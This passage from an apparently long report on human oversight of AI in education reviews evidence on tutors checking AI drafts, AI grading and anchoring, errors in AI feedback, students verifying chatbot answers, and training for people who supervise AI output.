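No students in the trial used LearnLM without supervision, so the results can't show how much, if at all, the tutors' checking helped. The tutors were experienced, and a new teacher might let more mistakes through. Both organisations running the trial had a product in it.

### The five factual errors

Google and Eedi report five factual errors in the 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%. In one, LearnLM gave the wrong number when repeating a student's answer about the highest common factor of 6 and 9. In another, it put a Chinese word in the middle of a message about triangles.

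After the trial, the supervising tutors looked for errors in the messages they had edited or rewritten. The researchers counted the 2,691 messages the tutors had approved unchanged, but nobody rechecked them for errors. The error total therefore leaves out any false statement that a tutor found plausible and approved unchanged.

The tutors' check caught five errors, so 0.1% is the lowest the error rate could be. In the online experiment, tutors who judged praise caught only a quarter of the errors. If the tutors in the trial did the same, LearnLM would have made 20 errors, and 15 would have reached students. The error rate would still be low (0.6%), but the trial provides no evidence for or against that figure.

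Eedi logged every draft, so it could still estimate how many approved messages contained errors. If an auditor read 600 randomly chosen approved messages and found no errors, the error rate among all approved messages would probably be below 0.5%, or about 13 messages in the whole trial. The audit would take five hours at 30 seconds per message.

### Eleven seconds per message

Supervised chats took longer than chats with a tutor alone (5.1 minutes against 3.9), but tutors could handle more of them at once. In a small simulation after the trial, six tutors played students while six others answered them, handling 3.5 chats at a time with LearnLM and 2.3 without it. Google and Eedi calculate that this raises a tutor's output from 35 chats an hour to 41.

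A typical supervised chat had about eight turns, so 41 chats an hour means about 330 drafts, or one every 11 seconds. In that time, the tutor has to read the student's latest message, remember where the conversation left off, and judge the draft. This pace may be unrealistic, because the simulation counted the chats at the moment a tutor asked for help or left a student waiting more than a minute. It didn't measure how many bad drafts the tutors let through at that speed.

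The estimated cost per chat fell from £1.00 to £0.86. LearnLM accounted for less than half a penny of the £0.86, and the tutor's time for the rest. A school or company that wanted to save more would have an incentive to give each tutor more chats and less time to check them.

### Choosing a suggestion

A tutor using Tutor CoPilot writes her own messages and presses a button when she wants help, rather than having to approve every message. The system then shows three possible replies, each using a different teaching strategy, and she can edit one, ask for others or ignore them all.

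Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Tutor CoPilot*, tested this with 783 tutors and 1,013 American students, mostly from low-income families. The tutors had worked for about two years on average at FEV Tutor, a chat-based tutoring company. The researchers randomly gave about half the tutors access to the tool for seven weeks.

Students passed the short test at the end of a lesson 66% of the time when their tutor had access to the AI, compared with 62% when the tutor did not (p < 0.01). Students of the lowest-rated third of tutors gained the most, with their pass rate rising from 56% to 65%. Among students of the least experienced third, the pass rate rose from 61% to 68%.

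Wang and colleagues estimate that having access to the tool raised the pass rate by four percentage points, while using it in a session raised the rate by 14. This implies that tutors used it in only about three sessions out of ten. Tutors with access asked students to explain their reasoning about 10% more often and gave less generic praise.

The researchers planned to judge the tool by end-of-year test scores but switched to the lesson tests because students moved between tutors with and without the tool more than expected. They found no significant effect on the end-of-year scores.

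Choosing among three replies makes a tutor compare them, whereas a tutor given a single draft can send it with one click. This might explain part of the benefit, but the trial didn't test it separately from the rest of the tool, and the tutors with access had also received extra training in using it. Tutors reported that some suggestions were too advanced for the student's age, but nobody measured how often they sent wrong ones. The less experienced tutors had the most to gain from the suggestions but may also have been the least able to recognise bad ones.

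### How far to trust an AI's marks

A teacher reviewing grades has more time than a tutor in a live chat, but qualified people can disagree about what grade a piece of work deserves.

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compared AI and human marks on a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken. Two people had marked each exam, and their marks differed by an average of 2.61 out of 35. The best of 171 AI set-ups had an average error of 1.64, although a set-up picked as the best of so many will probably do a little worse on the next exam. The marks also depended heavily on the instructions. A short passage telling the AI to be a strict grader raised the average error to at least 8 marks for 14 of 17 models with openly available weights, and three of them stopped grading. A department that rewords its instructions needs to test the tool again.

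A high correlation between AI and human marks can be misleading. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the correlation on handwritten university exams was 0.97, but the AI's marks were 0.68 higher on average, even with detailed marking schemes. Correlation doesn't detect this kind of error, because it would stay the same if the AI gave every student ten extra marks.

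AI graders can also be too harsh. *When LLMs Help* (2026) compared an AI's marking of mathematical proofs with that of graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants. The two groups of assistants agreed on the quality of a solution 87% of the time, while the AI agreed with the graduates 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. When the assistants disagreed, one had often missed an error. The AI often found the errors but penalized them more severely, and it sometimes marked a student down for using a different method from the reference solution. A teacher who knows that the student's method is valid can correct the mark.

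The AI did worse on essays. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a test of three leading systems on more than 750 undergraduate essays. The systems matched the degree class given by human markers only about half the time, and often misjudged the best and worst work.

These results don't support a single general correction, such as taking off half a mark. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) also found that agreement depends on the model, the prompt and the institution. A school therefore has to compare the tool's marks with its own teachers' marks separately for each kind of assignment.

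### When a suggested mark pulls the teacher's

A suggested mark can also change the teacher's own judgement through anchoring, which is people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have already seen. A teacher who would have given an essay 8 might give it 7 if the screen already shows 5.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* describes an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each saw a student's exercise scored 5 out of 10 and could change the score, which was always wrong. In one version it was too harsh, because four of the five answers were right and the student deserved 8. In the other it was too lenient. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the score came from an AI or from a colleague.

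The screen marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so a teacher could find the fair score by counting. According to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, even after teachers reviewed them, harsh scores labelled as the AI's were on average 22% further below the fair score than those labelled as a colleague's. For lenient scores, the label made no significant difference.

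This is hard to explain by the effort of checking, which was minimal and the same with both labels. Clearer evidence on the screen may therefore not be enough. Because every teacher saw a wrong score first, the experiment measures how much the AI label adds to anchoring, not anchoring as a whole. The students were fictional, and teachers might take more care over a grade that one of their own students would see.

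In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Professor Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, warns that the people promoting AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. A school that asks its keenest AI user to check the tool's grades should test how well that person catches errors.

There is little evidence on whether explanations help teachers grade. *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators’ grading and feedback practices*, a summary by the company Claire Labs of a study by Li and colleagues, reports that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. Educators much preferred explanations in ordinary language to highlighted words, but the online experiments show that people can like an explanation without catching more errors. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, an experiment planned by researchers in Australia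 and the United States, is closer to what schools need. The plan is for teachers to grade with no AI, an AI grade, or an AI grade and a rationale, while the AI's accuracy varies. The registration was written before there were results.

The simplest protection against anchoring is to hide the AI's mark until the teacher has given her own. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) used an AI in a similar role on 70 exams, comparing its marks with the instructor's to find possible inconsistencies in grading. The teacher then rereads only the exams where the two marks differ. This can make grading fairer but, like other designs in which the teacher grades first, it saves no time.

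A teacher who wants to save time can mark only some of the work without seeing the AI's mark. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* recommends human grading for students close to a grade boundary, where an error of two thirds of a mark can change the grade. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) recommends that the system flag uncertain, inconsistent or incomplete cases. The Cambridge results suggest adding the work with the highest and lowest marks. The teacher should also include some random work from the middle, since the AI may have given an outstanding essay a mark in the middle of a grade, away from any boundary.

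### Comments that the teacher has to confirm

When AI drafts written feedback rather than a score, a teacher has no single number to anchor on and can accept some of the draft while rejecting the rest. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) built FeedbackWriter, which helps teaching assistants review essays. For each item in the marking scheme, it highlights the relevant sentences, judges whether the student has met the requirement, and drafts a comment. The teaching assistant can change the highlighting or reverse the judgement. The boxes for the final comment and score start empty, so the student receives only what the teaching assistant enters.

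Lu and colleagues tested FeedbackWriter in an economics course at the University of Michigan, with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For the first of two assignments, half the students received feedback that assistants wrote with FeedbackWriter, and the other half received feedback written without AI suggestions. The groups swapped for the second. Students' revisions were 0.50 standard deviations better after the AI-assisted feedback, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. The students did not do measurably better on a test of what they had learned, given after the assignment.

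The improvement was larger when the assistants adopted more of the AI's critical suggestions. This could mean the suggestions were good, but the assistants may also have adopted more of them for essays that were easier to improve. The assistants said the AI helped them notice errors they had overlooked, and that its mistakes were easy to find and correct. But they could only report the mistakes they noticed, and the trial had no group that received the AI's comments unchecked.

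Highlighting the sentences the system considered would help the teacher with thirty essays check the comment about a missing counterargument. If nothing in the third paragraph is highlighted, she can tell where to look. But if she has already accepted twelve good comments, she may fill in the thirteenth box without checking.

### 2,389 comments and one instructor

In larger courses, an instructor may not have time to read every comment. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) studied a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* Seventy students answered up to 38 questions each and received 2,389 pieces of feedback from GPT-4, which had the instructors' model answers. One of the researchers read all the feedback for errors, and a second checked the errors the first had found.

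They found errors in 167 comments (7%), or about 2.4 per student. Students could easily spot some of them, such as when the AI rejected "0.3021 euros" because the model answer was "30 cents". Other errors sounded convincing and could teach students something false without their noticing. In question 7h, the AI treated a variable for whether a household had any children as the number of children. In the survey after the course, 93% of students rated the feedback as useful, so the instructor would not have learned about the errors from their ratings.

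At ten seconds per comment, reading all the feedback takes 6 hours and 38 minutes. Ten seconds is optimistic because many comments were around 100 words long. At 30 seconds each, reading them all would take almost 20 hours.

Feedback on wrong answers contained 137 errors, a rate of 11%, compared with under 3% for feedback on right answers. Two questions, 3f and 7h, accounted for 64 errors, and 13 questions had none. The table compares four ways to use this information, assuming ten seconds per comment and a reviewer who catches every error she reads.

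| Method | Comments read | Time | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 2,389 | 6 h 38 min | 167 | 0 |
| Random sample of 10% | 239 | 40 min | About 17 | About 150 |
| All feedback on wrong answers | 1,238 | 3 h 26 min | 137 | 30 |
| Five comments per question, then all feedback on 3f and 7h | About 320 | 53 min | About 72 | About 95 |

Checking a random sample of the feedback is good for estimating the error rate, which would be roughly 4% to 10%, but most students who received faulty feedback would not get it corrected. A reviewer who reads only the feedback on wrong answers finds 82% of the errors in about half the time a full review takes.

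With the last method, the instructor finds 43% of the errors in under an hour, without needing to know in advance which questions are bad. Almost half the comments on question 3f were wrong, so a sample of five would include at least one error about 96% of the time, compared with about 94% for 7h. Errors like these also tend to have a single cause. On 3f, the AI kept using a table from earlier in the exam instead of the new one. If the instructor corrects the prompt and regenerates the feedback, she can fix 34 comments at once, though she should sample the new versions too.

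This method works less well for errors that occur once or twice on many questions, and it would have left more than half the errors in place. That isn't acceptable for a graded exam. It may be acceptable for a mock exam if students know that comments can be wrong and have someone to ask, since the alternative in such a large course is usually no individual feedback.

A full review may catch fewer errors than the table suggests. If the instructor gets tired and catches only a third of the errors, as some of the physicians who checked AI-drafted messages did, she will find 56 in more than six hours. A careful reviewer using the last method would find more than that in 53 minutes.

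The best method also depends on how good the AI is. A newer model than GPT-4 would probably make fewer mistakes. At the 7% error rate, a full review takes about two and a half minutes per error found. At 1%, it takes 17 minutes, and most instructors could do more for their students with that time. The quick sample of each question would still be worth doing after every change to the exam, prompt or model, because one misread table can affect a whole class.

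The timing of a review also matters. The Munich students could get feedback as soon as they asked for it. Reviewing it before release would have made them wait for the instructor to finish, and reviewing it afterwards would have meant sending corrections to students who had already read the wrong explanation. For short practice questions, the instructor could test the AI on last year's answers before the exam, fix the worst questions, and then let students have feedback immediately.

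### Dashboards and alerts about students

A dashboard shows a teacher information about her students, and she has to decide what to do. It doesn't give her a message to approve or a mark to change. Eedi's dashboard, for example, shows which misconceptions individual students and the whole class seem to have, as well as data on effort and proficiency. The LearnLM trial did not test the dashboard.

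Eedi's multiple-choice questions have one right answer and three wrong ones, each linked to a common misconception. If a student picks B, a wrong answer, the dashboard can show the misconception linked to B. That explanation accurately reflects how the system reached its diagnosis, but the student may have picked B at random.

Suppose four students in a class of 30 have the misconception and choose B, while six others guess. On average, 1.5 of the guessers also choose B, so the dashboard lists five or six students and about 73% of the reports are right. If the teacher sets a second question on the same misconception and acts only when a student makes the same mistake on both, the share rises to about 91%. Eedi lets teachers put such questions to the whole class or a small group. If the dashboard lists only one student, asking her how she got her answer is quicker.

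The dashboard also misses students. On average, another 1.5 of the six guessers will have picked the right answer by luck and appear to understand the topic. A teacher who helps only the listed students will pass over them, so she should sometimes ask a student with a clean record to explain an answer.

As on the crisis hotline, a descriptive flag seems safer than a recommendation. If the dashboard shows "Five students chose B, which often means they add the denominators" instead of "Reteach fractions to these five students", the teacher can consider that two of the five missed last week's lesson and another was rushing to catch a bus.

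None of the tutoring and feedback trials described here measured whether teachers make better decisions with a dashboard. A school could test this by showing alerts for a randomly chosen half of the flagged students and withholding them for the rest, as the Copenhagen trial did with emergency calls. The teacher would record whether she plans to help each student and why. Short conversations with all the flagged students and a random sample of the others would then show how many alerts were right, how many students the software missed, and whether the teacher would have noticed the students who needed help without the alerts.

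## Students checking AI answers for themselves

When a student asks a chatbot for help with homework, no teacher sees the answer first, so the student has to check it. This is difficult because a student who knows enough about photosynthesis to reliably spot a wrong explanation often doesn't need an explanation. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a research review, notes that fluent output can be most persuasive when the learner knows least. It describes a study of beginners in which stronger students could ignore an AI's poor suggestions, while struggling students followed them and went further wrong.

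Some answers are easier to check than to produce. Suppose a 13-year-old has to solve the equations x + y = 10 and 2x + y = 14, and a chatbot tells her that x = 8 and y = 2. She may not know how to solve them, but she can put the numbers back in. The first equation works, but the second gives 18 instead of 14, so the answer is wrong. She has no such test if she asks where a tree gets most of its mass and the chatbot says "from the soil". Many students believe that already. (Most of it comes from carbon dioxide in the air and from water.)

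Students may start out trusting AI. *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026) surveyed 52 physics students before a lesson about language models. Of these, 79% agreed that the models solve introductory physics problems with high accuracy, and 54% agreed that the models can accurately check a student's work for mistakes. The first belief may well be true of current models, but the second is riskier because a student who leaves the checking to a chatbot has no separate way to catch its errors.

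### False beliefs and lost practice

A chatbot can leave a student with a false belief, such as that trees are made of soil. It can also deprive her of practice if she copies a correct answer without learning how to work it out.

False beliefs and lost practice need different remedies. Better models, reliable sources and careful checking all reduce false beliefs, but students still lose practice when a chatbot does their homework, even if it makes no mistakes. Giving students hints instead of answers protects practice, but a wrong hint can still mislead them.

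### A field experiment in Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested chatbots with nearly a thousand high school maths students in Turkey. The students practised problems in class, then took an exam without AI. During practice, one group had only their notes and textbook. Another also had a plain chatbot, similar to ChatGPT and based on GPT-4. A third had a tutor version, which gave teacher-designed hints and was instructed not to reveal the full solution.

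| Help during practice | Practice grades, compared with notes and textbook only | Grades on the later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with the tutor version did far better in practice but learned no more than students who had worked from their notes. Practice grades are therefore a poor measure of what students learn with AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI, including high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned.

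KQED reports that the plain chatbot answered the problems correctly only half the time. Its method was wrong in 42% of cases and its arithmetic in 8%. The rise in practice grades doesn't show that students caught these mistakes. If students working alone solve a third of the problems, for example, copying every answer from a chatbot that is right half the time would raise their grades by 50%.

The experiment shows that the plain chatbot reduced learning, but it can't show how much of the loss came from false beliefs and how much from lost practice. The tutor version withheld answers and also had the correct solutions, which kept its errors to a minimum, so separating the two harms would take two more groups.

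| | Gives full answers | Gives hints |
|---|---|---|
| Often wrong | Plain chatbot | Not tested |
| Has the correct solutions | Not tested | Tutor version |

The researchers think lost practice was the main problem, because students often just asked the chatbot for the answer. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, more accurate models won't solve the problem. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, as further evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning.

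### How many errors students notice

Researchers can measure false beliefs separately by planting errors in a chatbot's answers. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, using an online introductory statistics lesson with 177 college students and adult learners. Participants could use the chatbot as they liked while they worked through practice problems, and they also had an online textbook and search engines. Every answer had a button for reporting problems, and participants earned a small bonus for using it.

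*Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), from Stevens Institute of Technology, found that participants had on average only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. The lower accuracy suggests that many believed the chatbot, though some may have noticed errors without reporting them.

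Participants often decided whether to check an answer by asking themselves if it conflicted with what they knew. This works for someone who knows the subject, but a student who thinks that trees are made of soil would see no conflict in an answer that said so, and no reason to check it in the textbook. Other participants assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did.

Practice scores fell further for people who knew less about statistics and for women. People with little chatbot experience and people whose first language wasn't English were less likely to report errors, while people who trusted the chatbot less reported more of them. The study was quasi-experimental, so some of these differences could have other causes.

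In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave twelve maths problems to 252 learners (ages not given in the published summary). Some got no feedback, and the others got AI-written feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising when the feedback was wrong.

Yet people whose feedback was always wrong improved more between the first test and the last than people with no feedback. They were also more confused and spent longer on the problems. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly, and its situation is the closest to that of a real student, who gets right and wrong answers from the same tool. The tests before and after the lesson used the same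 questions, so the gains may not carry over to new problems.

Neither experiment measured how often an ordinary tool makes mistakes. The University of Wollongong reports error rates for SmartTest, a chatbot that gave feedback to law students. On questions about legal scenarios, 40% to 54% of conversations contained at least one piece of wrong or misleading feedback, compared with 6% to 27% on simpler short-answer questions. A teacher could use this difference to choose where students may rely on a chatbot, although the figures apply only to SmartTest.

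### Warnings, hedges and shorter answers

Many chatbots carry a warning that they can make mistakes. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) tested such a warning with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised systems of linear equations with help from a cartoon fox called Maddox. One group read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The other group read only that they should pay careful attention to his messages.

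Pupils who saw the warning asked for more hints, about 1.09 per step compared with 0.75 (p = 0.02). They made about as many errors and took about as long as pupils who did not see it. They may have asked for more hints because they felt less sure of themselves or wanted to see whether the hints agreed. A second hint is a weak check on Maddox, though, because it comes from the same source as the first.

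The experiment can't show whether the warning helped pupils catch errors, because the researchers wrote all of Maddox's hints in advance and none contained errors. They also couldn't report results from a final test, because many pupils missed it when classes were cancelled.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested two changes to a chatbot that made errors. When it expressed uncertainty in every answer, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Learners who give up on a chatbot that sounds unsure still have to learn the material from another source, and may not do so. When the chatbot gave shorter answers, learners got better at detecting logical errors but did not consult other sources more often.

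Shorter answers therefore seem worth trying. A permanent warning costs almost nothing, but there is little sign that it teaches students to check.

### Making students correct their own mistakes

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, looked for a way for AI to help learners without taking practice away. The errors were the learners' own, not the AI's. The researchers recruited 400 American adults online, averaging about 40 years old, who had failed to write an equation for a simple fencing problem. Each then attempted three practice problems and got one of four kinds of feedback after each attempt.

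In one problem, participants had to write an equation for a rectangular dog yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. One participant wrote x + 2y = 500, which leaves out a whole side. In the Socratic version, the AI tutor asked what the equation would be without a gate, then whether the gate took up the entire side or just 10 feet of it, and the participant arrived at 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. Participants who got explanations instead of questions read why the correct equation was right, and in one group the AI also explained each participant's mistake.

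| Feedback after each attempt | Score on similar test questions | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 6.8 |
| Correct answer and general explanation | 48% | 6.8 |
| The same, with an explanation of the learner's own error | 42% | 7.3 |
| Socratic questions | 54% | 13.3 |

The Socratic tutor led participants to the correct answer after 131 of their 206 errors (64%). On similar but harder test questions, they scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) above the average of the two explanation groups. This difference was only just significant (p = 0.048), and they had no advantage on the two questions that went beyond what they had practised. They also found the session less frustrating, although it took nearly twice as long. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the tutor's questions would not improve learning.

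People rated feedback with an explanation as more effective than the correct answer alone, but they did not reliably learn more from either type of explanation.

The extra time could account for some of the Socratic tutor's advantage, since the other groups might have learned as much from six more minutes of practice problems. Students also took the final test straight after the lesson. The tutor had the correct equation for every problem, so the experiment did not test what happens when a tutor leads a student, question by question, to a wrong answer.

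Results from adults online may not carry over to children. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year randomized trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 American middle schools. The tutor was designed to withhold answers, but it helped only when students asked. The median student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors. Standardized test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what Khan Academy practice achieves without generative AI. Asher and colleagues recommend a tutor that steps in after each mistake, because even a good questioning tutor does little for students who don't open the chat.

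### What students do with AI tools

*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, April 2026) reports on 500 conversations between AI tools and university students taking courses in biochemistry, medical science, data science and computer science. Most of the tools guided students with questions, feedback or hints, but the computer science students had an unrestricted assistant.

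Students were mainly looking for answers in 66.5% of conversations with the guided tools and 92% of those with the unrestricted assistant. Conversations that were mainly exploratory, such as asking how a process works or how two ideas connect, made up 15.5% and 2%, respectively. The courses differed in many other ways, so the restrictions on the guided tools may not explain the whole gap.

Students also used the guided tools mostly when an exam was close. Almost 60% of one biochemistry tool's use for the semester came in a single exam week. Students have less time to check answers just before an exam, when a mistake could also hurt them more.

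Students resisted guidance more when it was stricter. The same biochemistry students used two of the tools, one after the other. The first gave an answer if a student pressed for it, while the second responded only with questions until the student showed some understanding. On a scale from 0 to 1, resistance to guidance rose from about 0.16 with the first tool to 0.33 with the second. Students used the second tool later in the semester, when they were probably more tired, so its stricter design may explain only part of the increase.

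These figures need some caution because GPT-5 sorted the messages and matched a human rater's category 72% of the time. Asking for answers also isn't always a bad sign, since one tool was for practising past exam questions. According to the paper's introduction, students in the computer science course frequently pasted in assignment questions, but its human raters found no sign of dependence on assignments in 81% of the conversations they scored across all the tools.

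Kobler and colleagues did not measure whether students checked the answers. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) examined the ChatGPT logs of 36 students and found them questioning or verifying answers in only seven cases. Students may have checked other answers in a book, which the logs would not show. Even so, teachers probably shouldn't expect students to check answers unless the assignment requires it.

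### A routine for the classroom

The four-step routine below uses the example of the student who asks where a tree gets most of its mass and hears that it comes from the soil. The routine as a whole is untested, and some steps have better evidence than others.

| Step | Example | Has it been tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the question before opening the chatbot | She writes "from the soil, through the roots" | Partly, with adults online |
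| Compare the AI's answer with a trusted source | She reads the textbook page on photosynthesis | Only access to sources, which was not enough |
| Explain the key step in her own words, with the screen closed | "The leaves take in carbon dioxide, and the tree builds sugar and wood from it" | Not as a way to catch AI errors |
| Bring any disagreement to the teacher | "The chatbot says soil, the book says air" | No |

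The evidence for attempting a problem first comes from the two online experiments on meals. Making people think first reduced overreliance in one, but in the other, participants still gave up almost half of their correct first answers when the AI was wrong. Everyone in Asher and colleagues' experiment attempted each problem before getting feedback, so it can't isolate the effect of the attempt. Attempting a problem still gives students some practice, regardless of the chatbot's response.

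In the tree example, the student's attempt agrees with the chatbot's answer, and both are wrong. She can find the error only by checking the textbook, so she should check it even when nothing seems wrong. Li and colleagues' participants had a textbook and the internet and still missed most errors, which suggests that the teacher has to require the comparison, for instance by asking for a page number. For the pair of equations, the student can check the answer in a few seconds by substituting the numbers.

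Students may also reject a correct answer because its method is unfamiliar. In *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), junior-high students judged a maths chatbot by whether its method fitted their curriculum. One stopped reading as soon as the solution used something from high school. Judging by method is sensible for an exam that requires the taught one, but the solution may have been correct. Students should therefore record an unfamiliar method as a question for the teacher, not as an error.

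By explaining a step in her own words, a student can discover that she has copied something she doesn't understand. She may still miss an error, because people can explain false ideas fluently. The teacher will probably need to prompt her to explain the step, since the AI may not. Herklotz and colleagues found that GPT-4's feedback in the Munich mock exam hardly ever included guidance on how students could assess or monitor their own learning.

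Students may be reluctant to bring a disagreement to the teacher. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study of only eight students, participants trusted human experts more than AI but often avoided asking them for fear of judgment. They turned to AI because it was available and anonymous. A teacher could collect disagreements on unsigned slips of paper, or ask everyone to hand in one a week so nobody stands out.

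Pooling the slips could also catch errors that most students miss, because one slip is enough for the teacher to correct the whole class. If 30 students see the same wrong answer and each has a 15% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one of them notices is about 99% (1 − 0.85³⁰). The real chance is lower, because classmates often share a misconception and a chatbot may give each of them a different answer.

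The four steps might take five minutes per answer, so a student can't do them for 20 homework questions. The teacher could ask for the full routine on two questions and a quick check on the rest. Tiffany Li, who led the experiments with planted errors, told Stevens Institute of Technology that it may be better to save chatbots for later in a course, when students know the basics. For a new topic, the teacher could work through one AI answer with the whole class instead.

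Younger children will need more help. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* argues that primary pupils are probably less able to evaluate a chatbot's output because they are still learning to monitor their own thinking. This is a prediction rather than a test result, but it is a good reason for the teacher to do the comparison with them.

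To test the routine, a teacher could print ten AI answers on a recent topic, three of them wrong, and randomly choose half the class to use the routine while the other half reads the answers as usual. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* suggests including answers that are subtly wrong and answers that are right for the wrong reason, as well as obvious mistakes. The teacher should count how many wrong answers each group catches and how many right ones it rejects. Before the lesson ends, she should go through the three wrong answers with everyone, so that nobody leaves believing them. A week later, she should give everyone a short test without AI.

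## Training, authority and legal duties

A teacher can use a classroom test with planted errors to see how well her students check AI answers. Employers have to provide similar preparation for staff who check AI output as part of their job. These staff need to know the system's typical errors and to have practised rejecting wrong advice. They also need time, the power to override or stop the system, and protection from punishment when they override it in good faith. The evidence is stronger for some of these needs than for others.

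| What the overseer needs | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of typical errors | The dispatcher knows that "cardiac arrest" in a medical history can trigger the alert | Interviews in which professionals asked to know how systems fail |
| Practice in rejecting wrong advice | She handles simulated calls with some wrong alerts | Laboratory searches with inserted targets, with mixed results |
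| Time | The centre allows for checking when it plans shifts | Studies in which people with more time judged advice better |
| Power to override or stop | A written rule lets her send an ambulance whatever the software suggests | Staff accounts, such as the confusion over Hyper in San Diego County |
| Protection after a good-faith override | Her supervisor judges the decision by what she knew during the call | None of the trials tested it |

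Protecting dispatchers from discipline when they override an alert is untested, but the Copenhagen figures suggest it could matter. A dispatcher there who disagreed with an alert was right about 69 times out of 70. If her employer investigates the one missed cardiac arrest but never asks about unnecessary ambulances, obeying every alert is the safest choice for her career. A centre that wants dispatchers to obey every alert should make that a rule and pay for the extra ambulances, rather than leave dispatchers to obey out of fear of discipline.

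### People who overestimate their own ability

To decide whether to follow an AI, an overseer has to judge her own ability as well as the system's. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied how the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of less skilled people to overestimate their own skill, influences reliance on AI. Participants answered logical reasoning questions with an AI's advice. Those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little. For example, someone who believes she is right 80% of the time but is actually right 50% of the time sees no reason to defer to an AI that is right 70% of the time.

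The researchers tried two remedies. The first was an explanation based on the logical parts of each question, which did not improve people's judgement of themselves or their reliance on the AI. The second was a tutorial meant to correct people's view of their own skill and show them that the AI could be wrong. It helped people who had overestimated themselves to rely on the AI more appropriately, but it may have had the opposite effect on people who had underestimated themselves.

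An organisation should therefore adapt its training to each overseer. It could first ask her to decide 20 past cases without AI and guess how many she got right. A teacher who guesses 18 and scores 12 may benefit from seeing the difference, while one who guesses 10 and scores 16 may need encouragement to trust her own marking.

The tutorial mainly addresses underreliance, but the tutors who judged praise had more trouble with overreliance. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a thesis that includes the tutorial experiment, links overreliance to mistaken views of the AI's competence. It also reports that explanations and chat windows can give people an illusion of understanding, which can lead them to rely on the AI too much. Overseers should therefore see the AI's score on the 20 cases next to their own, broken down by type of case if there are enough cases. Logic questions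 are very different from emergency calls, so a call centre would still need to test whether seeing these scores changes its dispatchers' decisions.

### Simulated emergency calls in Nashville

Practice takes staff time that many call centres don't have. Training one new call-taker can take up to 720 hours of one-to-one instruction, which keeps experienced staff off the phones, according to *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026). The Vanderbilt University researchers worked with Nashville's emergency communications department on a system in which AI plays the caller.

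A trainer chooses one of 57 types of incident, such as a cardiac arrest or a building fire, and one of 100 caller profiles that vary in age, emotion and command of English. The trainee then talks to the simulated caller over ordinary call-centre telephone equipment. Afterwards, the system lists which steps of the protocol the trainee completed or missed and gives a reason for each assessment. Quality assurance staff check these assessments against the recordings.

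Over six months, 190 people used the system in 1,120 sessions, although one of the paper's charts lists 114 trainees for the same number of sessions. The researchers collected 5,244 minutes of audio. If that covers every session, the average session lasted less than five minutes, and users averaged about 28 minutes of practice each. With only 114 users, the average would be 46 minutes, still a tiny fraction of 720 hours.

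The first of Chen and Ma's four lessons from the deployment is to give staff a working version early. The researchers had assumed that trainees needed more types of incident, but after trying a prototype, the trainers realised that a wider range of callers mattered more. Trainees need different skills for a calm caller who reports a heart attack in fluent English than for a panicked caller who speaks little English.

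The second lesson is to ask the language model small, specific questions. The researchers turned 1,651 protocol requirements into formal rules. The model might judge whether the call-taker asked for the address, while a rule checks that the question came within the call-taker's first three turns. On 1,244 real calls, this method agreed with experts 94.3% to 95.9% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the best method that used only a language model. A reviewer can also check the assessment more easily by tracing each result to a rule and a moment in the call.

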